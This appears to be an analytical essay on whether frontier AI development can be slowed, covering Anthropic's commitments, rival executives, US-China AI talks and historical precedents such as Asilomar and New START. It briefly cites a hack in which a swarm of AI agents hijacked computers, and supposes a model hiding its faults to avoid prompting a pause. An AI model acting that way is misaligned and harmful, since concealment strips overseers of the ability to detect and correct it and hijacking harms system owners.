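Money is the most obvious pressure not to slow down. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, listed things Anthropic has done to speed AI up. The list, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, includes deals for $500 billion of compute, or almost $1 billion a week if spread over ten years. A training pause wouldn't waste all of it, because customers could use the chips in the meantime. But a company with such bills needs its revenue to grow, and it attracts customers mainly by having better models.

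Amodei answered Calvin with a list of his own, including the Mythos delay, strict filters on biological questions and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Both lists can be accurate, because Anthropic has given up revenue for safety several times while building the capacity to go much faster.

Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November adds shareholders who can sell if they think it is falling behind. According to Tech Trenches, the company warned in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". So far investors do not seem to mind. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's second essay, but the rise reveals little about what investors think of a delay. They had already known about one for a month, and some of the buying came from funds that had to buy because the stock was joining a major index. A longer delay, or one during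 which a rival took Anthropic's customers, would be a better test.

Chief executives disagree about whether the industry should slow down. Mark Zuckerberg suggested in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. His position makes sense if each company can judge its own risks and will act on them, but it is less convincing if, as OpenAI complains, a company that delays a model loses customers to one that doesn't.

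Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump also rejected Amodei's call and repeated his line that whoever wins AI wins. Trump's refusal is a serious obstacle to Amodei's plan, because competition law may forbid rivals from agreeing on how fast they develop a product. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. The White House Accord, which Trump signed two weeks later, covers monitoring and audits but does not limit the pace of development.

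### Pressure to slow down

Amodei gave two reasons for his change of mind in his September essay. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face hack, which made him worry that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

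He proposed three steps. Each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

Rivals responded more warmly than in 2023. Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support. So did Musk, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little to address Amodei's first concern, which is about research.

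Musk's reply shows how much the endorsements leave open. People who agree that the frontier should be "paced" may want slower research, slower releases or just better testing. None of these executives committed his company to a particular rate of progress. Their support did lead to concrete action on embedded evaluators, whom a company can let in without falling behind.

Public opinion seems to favour caution, at least in the United States. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Only 9% preferred to go as fast as possible with fewer rules. But a large majority also considered it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Many voters therefore want both caution and a lead, which this dispute treats as alternatives. The survey predates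 the Hugging Face hack, and Gallup did not ask how much of a slowdown people would accept, or for how long. A politician could cite it in favour of stronger testing, but it is weak evidence that voters would support a ten-year slowdown while China caught up.

### The United States and China

The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI. Their officials discussed it alongside trade in September, and *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Zhang, 2026) describes the exchanges as candid and constructive. Days later, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a regular dialogue. The White House said the two sides would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

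Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that, according to China's foreign ministry, the two countries would discuss the risks and benefits of AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. Washington calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while Beijing "respects the US side's wording" but still refers to artificial intelligence.

Guo Jiakun, a Chinese ministry spokesman, called the AI dialogue with the US an "important pathway" and said the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI (Yeni Safak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). The Chinese state newspaper Global Times was much more hostile to Amodei's September essay. Alberto quotes the newspaper as calling the essay's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

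This suspicion has some basis. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while denying it advanced chips and the equipment to make them. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also insists that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that he is asking China to stay behind. Chinese companies have their own ambitions too. Alibaba, for example, has a roadmap to superintelligence.

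On about 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that work on the US-China AI dialogue had begun. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state news report, quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. They were also setting up the channel for warning each other about serious incidents. He announced no limit on the pace of AI development, and neither government seems to have published an agreement from the November talks.

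Experts who spoke to VOA, an American government broadcaster, expected little more than this. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones are serious enough to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most that current relations allow. He says the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Similarly, in Roussel and colleagues' model, the country behind may prefer to race even when the leader would hold back.

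An incident channel is still worth having. If an American AI agent accidentally shut down a Chinese hospital, a quick explanation might prevent retaliation. The channel would also give officials practice at exchanging sensitive information, and a deal on the pace of AI would require much more of that. But a country can report its accidents promptly without slowing its AI development.

### Gene-splicing and nuclear weapons

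Scientists have paused dangerous research before. In July 1974 the American biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because the results might spread disease. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned these into official guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as evidence accumulated that most of the work was safe.

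This is close to a model case of the incremental strategy, with a short pause, graded rules and gradual loosening. However, the conditions were far easier than they are for AI. Most of the scientists worked at universities on public grants, which the government could withdraw. A laboratory that waited seven months might lose credit for a discovery, but it had no shareholders and no $500 billion of equipment on order. The experiments also couldn't speed up the next round by themselves. The most useful lesson for AI is probably that the organisers intended the pause from the start as time to agree on the rules under which work would resume.

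Nuclear arms control is a better guide to rivals who distrust each other. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, took effect in 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID, almost six years before the treaty lapsed in February 2026, and never resumed. An AI agreement that depends on frequent checks could lose them in a similar way.

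AI would be harder to limit than nuclear weapons. Private companies develop AI for customers who want more of it, whereas governments own nuclear weapons and nobody makes a living selling access to them. A small lead in AI might also grow, while a country with a thousand warheads gains little from one more.

Negotiations are slow as well. The first talks on limiting strategic weapons opened in November 1969 and produced an agreement in May 1972. If the length of task AI could complete doubled every four months, it would grow about 180-fold in the same time. An expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) says that slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating strategic arms treaties. That seems right for a treaty that has to be complete before anyone slows down. Governments might do better to agree on a modest limit quickly and improve it later, as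 long as each side believed the other would keep negotiating.

### From weeks to years

The record suggests that a company in a race will stop some of its training on its own for a few weeks when its models have visibly misbehaved. Anthropic has now done so without a particular incident prompting it. Companies can use the time well, as OpenAI did with its repairs in September. But each training pause so far has been shorter than the few months that usually separate the leading American companies, as one would expect if companies accept a delay only when they can keep their place. The short pauses also suggest that a company acting alone will not stop for a year, however worried its leaders are.

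Most of the pauses also followed a visible failure. If a model hid its faults, there might be no such failure to prompt a pause.

There is much less evidence about a coordinated slowdown lasting years, because nobody has tried one. The failure of the 2023 letter doesn't prove that it is impossible. The leading developers mostly didn't want to stop then, while several now say they would accept common limits. But a company that expects someone to refuse loses nothing by promising to slow down if everyone else does. Even Plan A puts the chance of anything like it happening at no more than 20%.

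OpenAI and Anthropic could test how serious they both are about slowing down. They could ask the American government for permission to pause the same kind of training for the same 30 days, and let the evaluators inside each company confirm that it had stopped. Neither would fall behind the other, and a month would use up only a small part of their lead over China. If the pause worked, they could try 60 days. They have not announced such a plan.
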